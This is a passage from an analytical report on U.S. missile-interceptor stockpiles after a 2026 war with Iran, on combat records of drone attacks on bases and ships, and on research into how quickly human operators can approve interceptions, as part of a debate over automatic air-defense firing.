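To estimate U.S. missile stocks, CSIS starts with two exhibits in the Pentagon's annual budget books. Exhibit P-5 lists how many missiles of each variant the services bought and what they paid, and Exhibit P-21 lists when deliveries are due. The analysts assume a missile lasts 20 years, so they count everything delivered since fiscal 2005, except missiles for foreign buyers and for research. They subtract 5 percent for training and testing, then whatever U.S. forces fired in earlier campaigns or gave to Ukraine.

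The number fired in 2026 is less certain. The analysts estimated it from the Pentagon's public statements, data from Gulf governments, the list of units in the region, and past firing habits. The estimate depends heavily on what share of the interceptors the allies fired, which is why the top of the April range for THAAD is 1.5 times the bottom.

The THAAD figures show how far such an estimate can move. The April numbers leave between 70 and 170 interceptors after the ceasefire. The July numbers leave 234 to 278, although the United States had fired few or none in the meantime. CSIS had raised the pre-war stock from 360 to 452, and subtraction puts the new estimate of use at 174 to 218, a little under the old one. (If the July stock includes missiles that arrived during the spring, actual use was higher.)

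The larger pre-war figure most likely reflects a change in the delivery schedule. For the April report, CSIS used budget books from June 2025, in which the Pentagon expected no THAAD deliveries to U.S. forces between August 2023 and April 2027. Park found that the fiscal 2027 books show earlier orders already arriving and the 2025 order due throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved its own orders ahead of those of allies. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of books, but it is consistent with the size of the increase, since the additional 92 interceptors come to about a year's production.

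News reports still repeat the old delivery schedule. *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted* (Winkie, 2026), a CNN report from July, said that no THAAD deliveries were forecast for 2026. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* repeated this in November. It also cited a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, that U.S. forces had used nearly 80 percent of their THAAD interceptors. That share is close to the highest April estimate (290 of 360) and far above the 48 percent at the top of CSIS's later range.

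Estimates of Patriot interceptors agree more closely on how many were used than on how many remain. El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting from December, gives more than 1,500 used and fewer than 1,700 remaining. The first figure agrees with CSIS's estimate, but the second could be twice CSIS's. CSIS leaves out up to 400 older PAC-2 missiles that may still be in the stockpile. Those missiles and the deliveries since July could explain about half the gap.

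### The Pentagon's denial

The Pentagon has not published its own numbers. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN in April that the military "has everything it needs" to act whenever and wherever the president decides, and gave ABC News a similar answer in July. Mike Waltz, the U.S. ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC that the people "leaking this nonsense deserve to be in jail", as Korte reported.

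The evidence against the denial is fairly strong. Three people who knew of the Pentagon's internal assessments told CNN that CSIS's April percentages closely matched the classified data (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026, *US at risk of running out of missiles*). A U.S. official told ABC News that the July figures roughly reflected usage. On September 14, the Defense Department's own inspector general told Congress that the war had caused a munitions shortfall. The inspector general estimated that the war had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, including $22.3 billion for munitions (Al-Monitor, 2026, *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall*).

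Read narrowly, though, Parnell's statement doesn't contradict CSIS. He said the military could carry out the president's orders, and CSIS also concluded that the United States had enough missiles to continue this war "under any plausible scenario". CSIS is worried about the next war, especially one with China. In December 2025, before the fighting began, Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, wrote that Patriot and THAAD stocks would stay strategically low until 2030, according to CBS reporting relayed in Antena 3's *Fostul șef al Armatei SUA, demis de Pentagon, a avertizat*.

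### Years to rebuild

During the 39 days, U.S. forces fired an average of about 31 Patriots a day, by Small Wars Journal's calculation. They were receiving about 20 new ones a month, according to Winkie, so an average day of the war used more than six weeks of deliveries.

Sources differ on the yearly figure, partly because they count different things. Twenty a month is 240 a year. ABC News attributes a figure of 183 a year to CSIS. Park puts total production of the latest Patriot at around 650 a year, with half going to allies, which would leave about 325. At that rate, replacing 1,500 Patriots would take more than four and a half years, and at 183 a year it would take more than eight. Park's estimate of three or more years depends on the 3,203 missiles in the fiscal 2027 request, and he doesn't expect the first of those before May 2029.

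Lockheed Martin makes 96 THAAD interceptors a year. If all of them went to U.S. forces, replacing those used in the war would take about two years. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also have outstanding orders, and both used a large part of their own stocks in the war.

These delays come from how the United States buys missiles. After Congress appropriates the money, the Pentagon needs several months to sign a contract. The manufacturer can then take 36 months or more to deliver the first missile and another 12 to finish the batch. CSIS puts the total at about 52 months. The "delivery time" of 3.5 to 5.5 years in summaries of the April report is this interval from appropriation to last delivery, according to the note reproduced in beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions*. It differs from the time needed to restore the stock, because missiles from older orders keep arriving.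 Cancian told the BBC that the missiles now arriving were funded in 2023, according to Army Times.

In July the Army awarded Lockheed a Patriot contract worth up to $58.6 billion through fiscal 2032. The company plans to make 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year by 2030 and eventually 400 THAADs. Gulf News names solid rocket motors as the biggest constraint on expansion. Park thinks the problem for these missiles "isn't money; it's time."

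### What price per shot leaves out

Cost comparisons usually set a $4 million Patriot against a $50,000 Shahed. CSIS lists the prices of several other weapons that U.S. forces can fire at a drone, mostly from aircraft. The last column divides each price by $50,000, the top of Pettyjohn and Campbell's $20,000 to $50,000 range for the Shahed. Using $20,000 instead would make every ratio two and a half times as large.

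| Weapon | Price | Shaheds for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| JAGM, a helicopter missile (anti-drone use under study) | $249,000 | 5 |
| AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 9 |
| AIM-120 AMRAAM, a longer-range air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 21 |
| Patriot | $3.9 million | 78 |
| SM-6 | $5.3 million | 106 |

The ratio compares the price of the shot with the price of the drone, but the defender fires to protect whatever the drone would hit. A shot is worth taking if

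*hit chance × chance the drone would otherwise hit × value of the damage > price of the interceptor.*

If an interceptor hits 80 percent of the time and a drone that isn't intercepted has an even chance of reaching something that matters, firing a Patriot is worth the money when the damage would exceed about $10 million. For a Sidewinder, the threshold is about $1.1 million. Protecting soldiers asleep in a barracks easily justifies either expense. So does protecting the AN/TPY-2 radar that guides THAAD interceptors, since the United States has received only 13 of these radars. CSIS accepts this reasoning for the million-dollar AMRAAM. It thinks using the missile is better than saving it and taking a hit, but doesn't consider that a long-term solution.

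Price can also understate the cost of firing an interceptor. A Patriot fired at a drone in 2026 is unavailable against a later ballistic missile, and no other weapon is a good substitute. The damage from that missile may be many times the Patriot's $3.9 million price. When a weapon takes years to replace, the number left is a better guide to the cost of a shot than the price.

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones, worth at most $100 million, in the first four days of the war. Firing one AMRAAM at each would have cost about $2.1 billion, and one Patriot at each about $7.8 billion. The Pentagon asked for far more than either sum, $95 billion, for munitions in fiscal 2027 alone, according to Park in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. But 2,000 Patriots would have been most of the pre-war stock.

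CSIS found that U.S. forces rarely fired Patriots and SM-6s at cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early on. Helicopters and jets shot down many of the drones with guns and air-to-air missiles. El Balad's summary lists U.S. Patriot use against both drones and missiles without a breakdown, so the share fired at drones is uncertain.

If CSIS is right about this, the depletion figures mostly measure defense against ballistic missiles, while the case for removing human approval is largely about drone swarms. In that case, the Patriot stock doesn't show that swarms use up defenders' interceptors before they overwhelm their crews.

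### Weeks of depletion and minutes of decision

The stock figures cover weeks and months, whereas saturation happens within one engagement window. A base could lose a building because its crew couldn't approve interceptions fast enough, leaving missiles in the launchers at the end of the raid, or because the launchers were empty. CSIS's method can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it counts how many interceptors left the national stock and doesn't record what was in a given launcher when the attacker got through.

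The average rate of attack also doesn't show whether crews could keep up with a concentrated raid. About 2,500 drones and ballistic missiles in four days is one every 2.3 minutes across the whole region, a pace at which a few crews could approve interceptions without much trouble. A raid that puts 40 of them over one base in three minutes hardly changes that average.

The figures show that the national stock was not the binding limit in the 2026 war. After the first week, Iran's drone launches fell by 83 percent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 percent, and CSIS judged the remaining interceptors sufficient. Some attacks still got past the defenses, killing people and badly damaging bases, though Park reports that they didn't diminish U.S. and coalition operations. Hundreds of interceptors remained in stock when those attacks got through, so the cause was something else, which may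 have been an empty launcher nearby, a radar gap, a miss, or a slow decision.

Low stocks can still weaken a defense in a single raid, in three ways.

There aren't enough interceptors to fill the launchers. Eight THAAD batteries with 48 interceptors each need 384, and the roughly 250 left in July would fill about five. A battery that starts a raid half loaded runs out twice as soon.

Low stocks may also lead to rationing. Park warns that they may force the United States and its partners "to take more risks with interceptions". According to Army Times, that could mean saving interceptors or firing only at the most dangerous threats. A crew under such orders has to judge whether each target is worth a missile as well as whether it is hostile. Approval therefore takes longer, which weakens the skeptics' argument that it doesn't matter. Rationing also gives the person a useful judgment to make.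 An automatic weapon could apply a fixed rule about which targets to ignore, but if commanders leave it set to engage everything, it will use up the scarce interceptors first.

The third is that approval delays may have run the stock down, since a crew with no time to check whether its first shot hit fires two. Some of the 1,500 Patriots were probably second shots of this kind. Faster approval probably would not have saved many of them, because a ballistic missile falls faster than the supersonic missile in the earlier example, and even automatic firing left no time to check the first shot against that one.

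Ukraine is a much clearer case of exhaustion. Russia has been launching up to 350 ballistic missiles a month, according to *Ukraine's Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026), an article by Steptoe, a law firm that follows arms exports. President Volodymyr Zelensky says Ukraine receives about 12 Patriot interceptors a month. If every one hit, they would stop about 3 percent of 350 missiles. Ukraine also has some stocks and other deliveries, and it intercepted about 15 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in July 2026. Its crews have to calculate when to fire at all, and removing human approval would not help them.

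The shortage of American interceptors seems to have limited a decision to attack before it limited a defense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* refers to reports that having too few interceptors persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran. That is a serious consequence of depleted stocks, but it did not change how quickly radar operators had to make decisions.

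### Cheaper interceptors

For drones, the United States is trying to escape the shortage by buying weapons that cost far less than a Patriot. Congress put several billion dollars toward low-cost systems in the fiscal 2026 reconciliation bill, according to CSIS, which also describes the main anti-drone weapons:

- APKWS is an unguided helicopter rocket with a laser seeker added.
- Coyote, made by Raytheon, and Roadrunner, made by Anduril, are interceptor drones that crash into the attacker.
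- C-RAM is a rapid-fire gun developed from the Navy's Phalanx. It needs no missiles, but its shells come down somewhere, which limits its use near towns.

U.S. forces did not have enough cheap interceptors in the 2026 war, so pilots fired million-dollar missiles at drones. Firing two interceptors at each of the 2,000 drones in Iran's opening attacks would take 4,000. The United States has already copied the Shahed as a $35,000 attack drone called LUCAS. If industry could make an interceptor for the same price, 4,000 would cost $140 million, about as much as 36 Patriot missiles. A large share would have to be at the right bases beforehand, since Iran launched most heavily at the start.

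But success would remove what the skeptics see as the main limit on defense against drones. How fast a single operator can approve interceptions could then become the limit, as in the worked raid, and the officers who want automatic firing would have a stronger case than they had in 2026.

None of these cheap weapons can stop a ballistic missile, so the stockpile argument should hold for ballistic missiles until the new Patriots and THAADs arrive in large numbers, around 2029 or 2030. It may hold for longer against China, which has thousands of missiles. CSIS considered even the pre-war stocks too small against China.

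## Combat records: where defenders lost time

Accounts of single attacks can sometimes explain why a drone reached a particular building, which stock estimates can't do because they cover whole regions. The most detailed public accounts are of attacks on American bases and ships in the Middle East since October 2023. In the two deadliest of these attacks, the defenders failed before anyone had an interceptor launch to approve.

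### One brigade and eight bases

The longest record comes from the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the U.S. Army's 10th Mountain Division, which defended eight bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan against Iran-backed militias. Those were more than half of the American bases in the region. Pettyjohn and Campbell count about 115 drones fired at the eight bases between October 18, 2023, the day of the al-Tanf raid, and February 7, 2024. The brigade shot down 93 of them, or about 81 percent.

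Most of the soldiers who shot down the drones were not air defense specialists. Three of them shot down 28 in total. The previous unit had faced only a few attack drones, but the brigade's commander, Col. Scott Wence, prepared for more. He let junior officers decide how to respond to an incoming drone and required them to take extra training for it. An officer already in the operations center can consent in seconds, whereas finding a senior one could use up the whole engagement window. Wence may therefore have made approval much faster without removing it.

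The eight bases had different radars and weapons, which allows a rough comparison. Al-Asad Airbase in western Iraq had radars with a 12-mile range instead of the usual 4 miles, on fairly flat ground, and its crews shot down 39 drones in a row. If all 39 came within those months, the eight bases shot down 54 of the other 76 or so drones fired at them, or 71 percent. A defense that stops 81 percent of drones would shoot down 39 in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The whole brigade identified and approved targets by hand, so the obvious difference is the longer warning al-Asad's radars gave. But al-Asad also had more layers of weapons than the remote bases, and Pettyjohn and Campbell credit the radar with only part of the streak.

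The militias exploited the same weakness. They often knew where the American radars stood, probably from informants and small commercial drones, and they flew their own drones through gaps in the radars' coverage and behind high ground. This fits the soldiers' view that detecting drones early was their biggest problem.

Once a drone appeared, crews lost much of their remaining time identifying it. The brigade fixed this itself by switching from camera images to procedural identification, so crews mostly applied a rule that commanders had set in advance instead of judging each drone. The rule works best in airspace where no American aircraft belongs and worst in the landing corridors that the militias' drones were already using. There, it can misidentify a hostile drone as friendly, or a friendly aircraft that strays out of its corridor as hostile. The officer's consent is then the last check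 on the rule, but Pettyjohn and Campbell don't say whether it ever caught a mistake.

The brigade couldn't fix the software. Each defensive system had its own screen, so soldiers had to watch several at once before they got to the menus. At two seconds a click, 14 clicks take 28 seconds, about half the time available to a crew with a 4-mile radar, which had a minute at most. Supporters of automatic firing can fairly cite this delay, because a weapon in supervised automatic mode skips both the menus and human approval, but a launch button would also save most of that time.

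The combat record partly supports both sides. The base with the best radar had the best results while keeping human approval, and the brigade's most useful change was to its identification rule. But the manual process was slow even for one drone, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect it to fail against larger attacks. The brigade's experience can't confirm that forecast, because its attackers came one or two at a time. In the largest attack, five Shahed-136s arrived 15 minutes apart, so an officer who spent two minutes on each would have had 13 minutes before the next one.

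The launchers may have been closer to their limit than the officers were. The brigade's most reliable weapon was the Coyote. Air Force personnel interviewed for the FPRI chapter said the Coyote launcher at al-Tanf held two missiles and the operator had to fire both at a single target. Reloading took about 45 minutes. One such launcher, facing five drones 15 minutes apart, could have engaged only the first and fourth. Pettyjohn and Campbell don't say which base this attack hit or how many launchers it had, but they report that Coyotes were so scarce that the brigade moved them between bases nearly every day.

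The brigade also tried prototypes of newer weapons. These had easily beaten imitation drones in US tests, but all failed against real ones. Buyers should remember this when a firm cites test-range results to sell automatic firing.

Much of what is known about the brigade comes from its own soldiers, who are probably readier to blame the radar for a missed drone than their own hesitation. Pettyjohn and Campbell give no individual causes for most of the roughly 22 drones that the brigade didn't shoot down. They do describe an early failure at al-Tanf, where the camera rule was one cause, but the operations center also responded "slowly and indecisively", according to an account they quote.

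### Tower 22: a drone on the screen

On January 28, 2024, a Shahed-101 hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. It killed three soldiers in their quarters and wounded more than 70. The official explanation changed twice. At first, officials said the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base. About a week later, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, the military's initial assessment was that nobody had detected it, perhaps because it flew so low. The full investigation found that the radar had picked it up.

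The Washington Post obtained that investigation, and Stars and Stripes (2025) published the newspaper's account. Just past 4 a.m., the base received a report that militias were on social media discussing an attack, and the second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 5:30, the team was following an American surveillance drone as it came in to land. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The team kept watching the friendly drone and kept its best camera on it. At 5:35, the Shahed exploded in the living quarters. Soldiers on the team later recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter.

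At its listed speed of 75 miles an hour, a Shahed-101 covers five miles in four minutes, so the radar at Tower 22 probably detected it at about the normal distance for the region. Four minutes is twice the longest time Pettyjohn and Campbell give for the brigade's whole manual process, so the crew had enough time but didn't use it.

Firing without approval would not have helped that day, because the base had nothing that could shoot down a drone. Its only defenses were electronic warfare systems, which jam or disrupt a drone's controls and navigation. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that Iranian-made drones following a preprogrammed route are immune to jamming. Four months before the attack, the Army's command for the Middle East had turned down a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The command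 also refused a better radar. An airman who had served at Tower 22 in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that a radar there was broken 80 percent of the time.

If the Army had sent the launcher, Tower 22 would be a fairly good argument for supervised automatic mode, because a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire while its crew is looking at something else. It would also have been a hard place to use that mode, because the base's radars didn't classify objects as drones and an American drone was landing at that moment. FPRI's interviewees say the Coyote system won't work if it detects a friendly transponder nearby, so American fighters have to stay more than 10 miles away. If the landing drone was transmitting, a Coyote launcher might not have fired, whoever had authority over it. Removing approval would have helped only with software that could reliably tell the attacking drone from the American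 one.

Software could have sounded the alarm with much less certainty than it would have needed to fire an interceptor. A false alarm wakes 350 people, while a mistaken shot may bring down an aircraft, so the base could have set the alarm to go off for any unidentified object heading toward it. People ran barefoot to the bunkers after the explosion. If they had been given three of the four minutes of warning, many could have been inside before it.

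The investigators put most of the blame on the watch team and its leaders. The night crew at Tower 22 worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Soldiers were confused about their roles, and their drills were inadequate. The Army responded by cutting the shift to eight hours, assigning more leaders and adding training. Wence had already given his junior officers the authority that the Tower 22 crew felt it lacked.

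With better staffing and training, the crew would probably have raised an alarm, since only one person needed to watch the rest of the sky while the others followed the landing. They still could not have intercepted anything without the launcher that the Army had refused. The public version of the investigation doesn't establish much more, because the Army withheld more than half of its more than 4,500 pages and redacted much of the rest.

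### Port Shuaiba and the Gulf

The deadliest attack on American troops in the 2026 war also used a single drone. On March 1, the day after the war began, a jet-powered Shahed dived vertically onto a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbor in Kuwait. It killed six soldiers and wounded more than 30, according to *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (News, 2026).

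Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, which drew on a heavily redacted copy of the findings. The troops had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 the all clear came over a loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone hit about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Survivors remembered hearing an unfamiliar sound for about 10 seconds before the explosion. Because the drone had not been detected, there was no interception to approve, and the person who gave the all clear did not know it was coming.

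Military briefers told the families that nobody saw the drone because it used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time. Fakti's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone*, a Bulgarian summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the drone's vertical dive probably made it harder to tell where it had come from and that its jet engine made it faster than the usual propeller-driven type. The detailed reasons are in a separate classified report.

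The other explanation is that the port had very little equipment that could detect a drone. The Army stated that all its installations in Kuwait had layered defenses against missiles and drones, but one soldier told the investigators that there was "no air defence that I was aware of". The Associated Press, in an account carried by The Straits Times, had found that the only American air defense covering the port was a Patriot system ill-equipped to shoot down drones, stationed near Camp Arifjan, the larger base the soldiers had come from. In a letter to the regional commander, Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) cited reports that the military could not supply a counter-drone system called EAGLS because it didn't have enough of them. Defense Secretary Hegseth had told her that nobody had denied any such request. If the port had no radar suited to small, low-flying aircraft, the failure to detect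 this drone is weak evidence about the drone's technology.

The investigation isn't well placed to resolve this. The Army was investigating its own conduct, and The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reported that a U.S. official told the Associated Press the purpose was to establish facts and circumstances, leaving any wrongdoing to a different kind of inquiry. More than 50 of the investigation's nearly 400 pages are blank.

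By the Army's account, one undetected drone did the damage in the Kuwait strike 20 minutes after the all clear, and no crew was too busy with other targets to stop it. Before that account came out, HNGN's *Iran's Drone Swarms Are Straining U.S. Air Defenses*, published in the first weeks of the war, had treated the strike as an example of saturation, a reminder that enough cheap attackers will get through any air defense.

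The attacks on Port Shuaiba and Tower 22 led to full investigations because people died, which skews the public record toward failures of detection and warning. A crew that sees a drone but can't shoot it in time can still sound the alarm, and people can get to shelter, as soldiers of 2/10 did when they had enough warning. When the drone then wrecks a hangar or an empty building, the public hears little more about it. Slow approval could have caused a fair number of the leakers that nobody has publicly explained.

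Figures from the Gulf states don't fill this gap. In one March 2026 tally, the United Arab Emirates reported that Iran had launched 35 drones and nine ballistic missiles at it. The defenders brought down 26 of the drones, and the other nine crashed on Emirati soil. They stopped eight of the missiles, and the ninth fell into the sea. HNGN also reports that Pentagon officials told Congress in classified briefings that early waves of drones had got through. HNGN doesn't say why the drones got through in either case.

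In the tally, drones got through more often than ballistic missiles, even though missiles leave defenders far less time to decide. This hints that approval time was not the main problem. But there were nearly four times as many drones as missiles, so crews could still have fallen behind on approving shots at them. The drones may also have flown below the radar, or the defenders may have been short of weapons to fire at them. One day's numbers from one country aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

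### Seconds in the Red Sea

Ships in the Red Sea had far less time than the bases. Between November 2023 and January 2025, American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones there. The International Institute for Strategic Studies recorded 315 attacks on ships up to December 2024. Only 18 percent caused damage, mainly to commercial ships, and none directly damaged an American warship.

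The commander of the USS Carney described engagements of 9 to 20 seconds, which are the best evidence from combat that a person may have no time to approve a shot. They are hard to interpret because Pettyjohn and Campbell, who quote him, don't say what event starts the clock or whether a sailor approved each shot. If sailors did, they took only a few seconds, close to the 6 seconds that the Naval Postgraduate School engineers allowed for consenting to a shot the computer was ready to carry out. That would mean the Navy kept human approval even in some of the fastest engagements of the campaign. If the ships were firing automatically, the short engagement times would explain why.

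At least once, a Houthi cruise missile got through a destroyer's outer defenses and the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down within a mile. A subsonic missile covers that last mile in about five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to usefully approve a shot. This is the strongest case in the combat record for letting at least one weapon fire without human approval. It's not clear why the outer defenses failed. The interceptors may have missed, the radar may have detected the missile late, or the crew may have been slow.

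Another destroyer, the USS Stockdale, faced four ballistic missiles that arrived with "absolutely zero indications and warning", according to Vice Adm. Brad Cooper. The ship changed course and speed, fired, and stopped three of them. The crew let the fourth go because it was going off course. The Navy usually fires about two interceptors per missile, so that decision saved about two on a ship that can't easily reload at sea. The decision required knowing where the missile would come down, so software that predicts a missile's path could make the same choice if someone had set the weapon to ignore missiles that will miss.

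Eleven minutes later, the Stockdale's radar detected something slower, probably a cruise missile. F-35 fighters shot it down, guided by E-2 radar planes from a carrier more than 500 miles away. A second salvo of drones and cruise missiles came within a few hours, and another destroyer directed Air Force F-16s against it. The radar planes and fighters could meet these weapons long before they reached the ship, so its crew had minutes instead of seconds to make decisions.

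The Navy also gained time by following its doctrine of firing a ship's longest-range missile first and moving to shorter-range ones if that misses. Retired Rear Adm. Fred Pyle explained that engaging at the longest range is meant "to give yourself decision space". The Navy used 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 20 SM-3s and 20 shorter-range Sea Sparrows, along with 160 shells from the ships' 5-inch guns. The missiles alone cost more than a billion dollars. A ship that saved its best missiles for the worst threats would let cheap drones come closer before firing, which would leave its crew less time to approve each shot. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend considering this change, and they pair it with automated command and control because sorting false tracks and telling friend from foe took up so much of the operators' attention.

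The Navy probably has the data to determine how much time approval took, but the timings are not public. The ships' Aegis combat system records its radar picture digitally, and the Navy sent those recordings home and analyzed every engagement. The analysis took nearly 40 days at first and routinely less than 48 hours by the end.

### Two hundred targets in one night

The Red Sea salvos grew over time, but the largest raid in these accounts came on the night of April 13, 2024, when Iran launched drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Israel. FPRI's chapter describes the drone attack, based on interviews with American personnel.

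Twelve American fighters covered three corridors along the drones' expected routes. Eight were F-15Es with eight missiles each and four were F-16s with six, 88 missiles in all against more than 200 targets. Their crews identified each target themselves. A Shahed flies about as fast as a car on a highway, so a pilot with 20 or so objects on the radar had to check a moving map for roads and then look through an infrared camera for headlights before firing. The flash of each launch blinded the pilots, who were wearing night-vision goggles, so they had to fly on instruments until their sight came back.

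Even with all this work, the jets used up their missiles within 20 minutes, with each F-15E firing about once every two and a half minutes. They then handed their targets over to other fighters waiting on alert. If software had identified the targets and fired, the first jets would have run out sooner and stopped few if any more drones, because they were limited by the number of missiles they carried, as the skeptics would expect.

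The fighters met the drones far from Israel and were much faster, so they could let some pass, fall back toward the area they were defending, and start again. One defender described doing this repeatedly. The extra time let crews spend a minute or more on each identification. A base crew with a 4-mile radar and 20 drones on its screen would have about a minute for all of them. None of these accounts includes a crew in that position with full launchers, although removing approval should help most in that situation.

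## Approval rates and the effect of adding operators

Like the combat accounts, U.S. Navy exercises don't show how fast a crew could approve interceptions in a mass attack, according to *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019). The two Navy laboratory researchers wrote that fleet exercises pit a ship against one or two threats at a time, while a strong enemy would send salvos of five or six. The practice targets didn't match the speed of real ones, and nobody had the equipment to record how the people performed. The researchers wanted tens to hundreds of data points to plot how a ship's defense holds up as attacks grow, but exercises supplied one or two a year, and the Navy relied on experts' "guesstimates" for the rest.

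Laboratory experiments offer some help, but most of them put people in charge of their own side's drones or missiles.

### How many vehicles one person can manage

One set of experiments used the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the U.S. Navy can redirect in flight. Cummings described the controller's job as following the missiles on a map and sending them to new targets when the battle changes. In one simulation, 42 U.S. Navy personnel each managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. With 16, they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. The results suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

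If that figure carries over to air defense, the operator in the worked raid, who took 20 seconds per approval, could sustain about two approvals a minute instead of three. With a 12-mile radar, he would approve 12 interceptions in the 345-second window instead of 17. The correction probably matters less with a 4-mile radar, because most people can work at full speed for a minute and a half.

The Tomahawk controller has an easier job than an air defense operator in two respects. He already knows whose missiles they are, and a missile he ignores flies on to its original target, whereas a drone the operator ignores hits the base.

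In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared this experiment with others. For each one, they recorded the most vehicles one person controlled effectively and how much of the work the software did.

| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, little automation | person | person | 1 |
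| Small drones with an autopilot | person approves | person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | person | person approves | 2 |
| Up to four drones | person approves or can veto | person approves | 4 |
| Armed drones | person approves | person approves | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defenses | person approves | person chooses or approves | 5 |
| Search munitions | software | person approves or can veto | 8 |
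| Tomahawk missiles | software | person approves | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues concluded that one operator can control four or five vehicles when the operator has to approve what the software proposes. The number reaches eight to twelve only when the software can act on navigation or mission decisions unless the operator vetoes it. Supporters of automatic firing could cite this, along with the finding that people who must approve every step do much worse as their workload rises.

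But the highest number in the table comes from an experiment in which the person still approved the mission decisions. The Tomahawks navigated themselves, as most interceptors do after launch. An operator approving interceptions is therefore more like the Tomahawk controller than like someone steering five drones. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers assigned the automation levels afterwards to studies done for other purposes, and "effectively" usually meant that an expert observer found the performance acceptable.

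The number of drones one person can control also doesn't measure how fast that person can approve interceptions. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that predictions of this number must include the time the drones spend waiting for the operator, because the wait can make the whole system fail. In air defense, an operator who can follow 12 tracks may still reach the twelfth too late to intercept it.

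In a November 2021 test at Fort Campbell by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person at a time commanded a swarm of up to 139 aerial drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same program tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

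Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent exceeded the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". That is tolerable in a survey of buildings, but a few minutes is longer than the whole engagement window a 4-mile radar allows, so an air defense operator overloaded for that long could miss an entire raid.

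The estimates are not very reliable. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and the team had to estimate visual workload with a model because the commander's virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker. The only two commanders had both helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so their results are weak evidence of what an ordinary soldier could do.

The commanders also didn't approve engagements. They gave groups of robots a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose which robots would go. The robots recognized enemies by reading printed tags and looked up the response in a table. This is decent evidence that one person can direct a hundred machines by group, but it doesn't measure how quickly someone can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

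Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people perform when the number of objects on the screen changes, as it can in a raid. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteer had to name its color and rate the effort. Adding or removing a few drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. Volunteers did worse when the number rose by eight or more than when it stayed the same, and slightly better when it fell by that much.

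An operator who has been watching four tracks when 20 more appear may therefore perform worst when he most needs to be fast. But the volunteers were not soldiers, they had watched a five-minute training video, and the task did not require them to judge whether to shoot. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring.

### Getting more approvals from one crew

In the example raid, the operator of a radar with a 4-mile range had 95 seconds, enough for four approvals at 20 seconds each. He can approve more interceptions than that without any weapon firing by itself.

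The least controversial way to speed up approvals is to give the operator a better screen. Cutting an approval to 15 seconds allows six in the window, and cutting it to 10 allows nine. The 14-click interface wastes time, and ships have a similar problem. Iversen and DiVita describe a tactical action officer, the person in charge of fighting the ship, who has to follow the Aegis combat system on one terminal, an audio handset, a chat program, several web pages and a radio channel. None of these combines its information with the others. Cowen and Williams (2021) argue in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* that designers should bring the information to the task so that the operator doesn't have to collect it. They point to a Navy display that listed completed, current and upcoming ship-defense tasks as icons, which reduced the searching and filtering operators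 had to do.

Software can also rank the targets and propose a weapon for each while a person still approves the shots. If the Naval Postgraduate School engineers' estimates are right, an operator could give 6 approvals in 95 seconds when choosing from a full list, 11 when judging a single suggestion and 15 when consenting to shots that are ready to fire. A good proposal would then add more approvals than a second operator.

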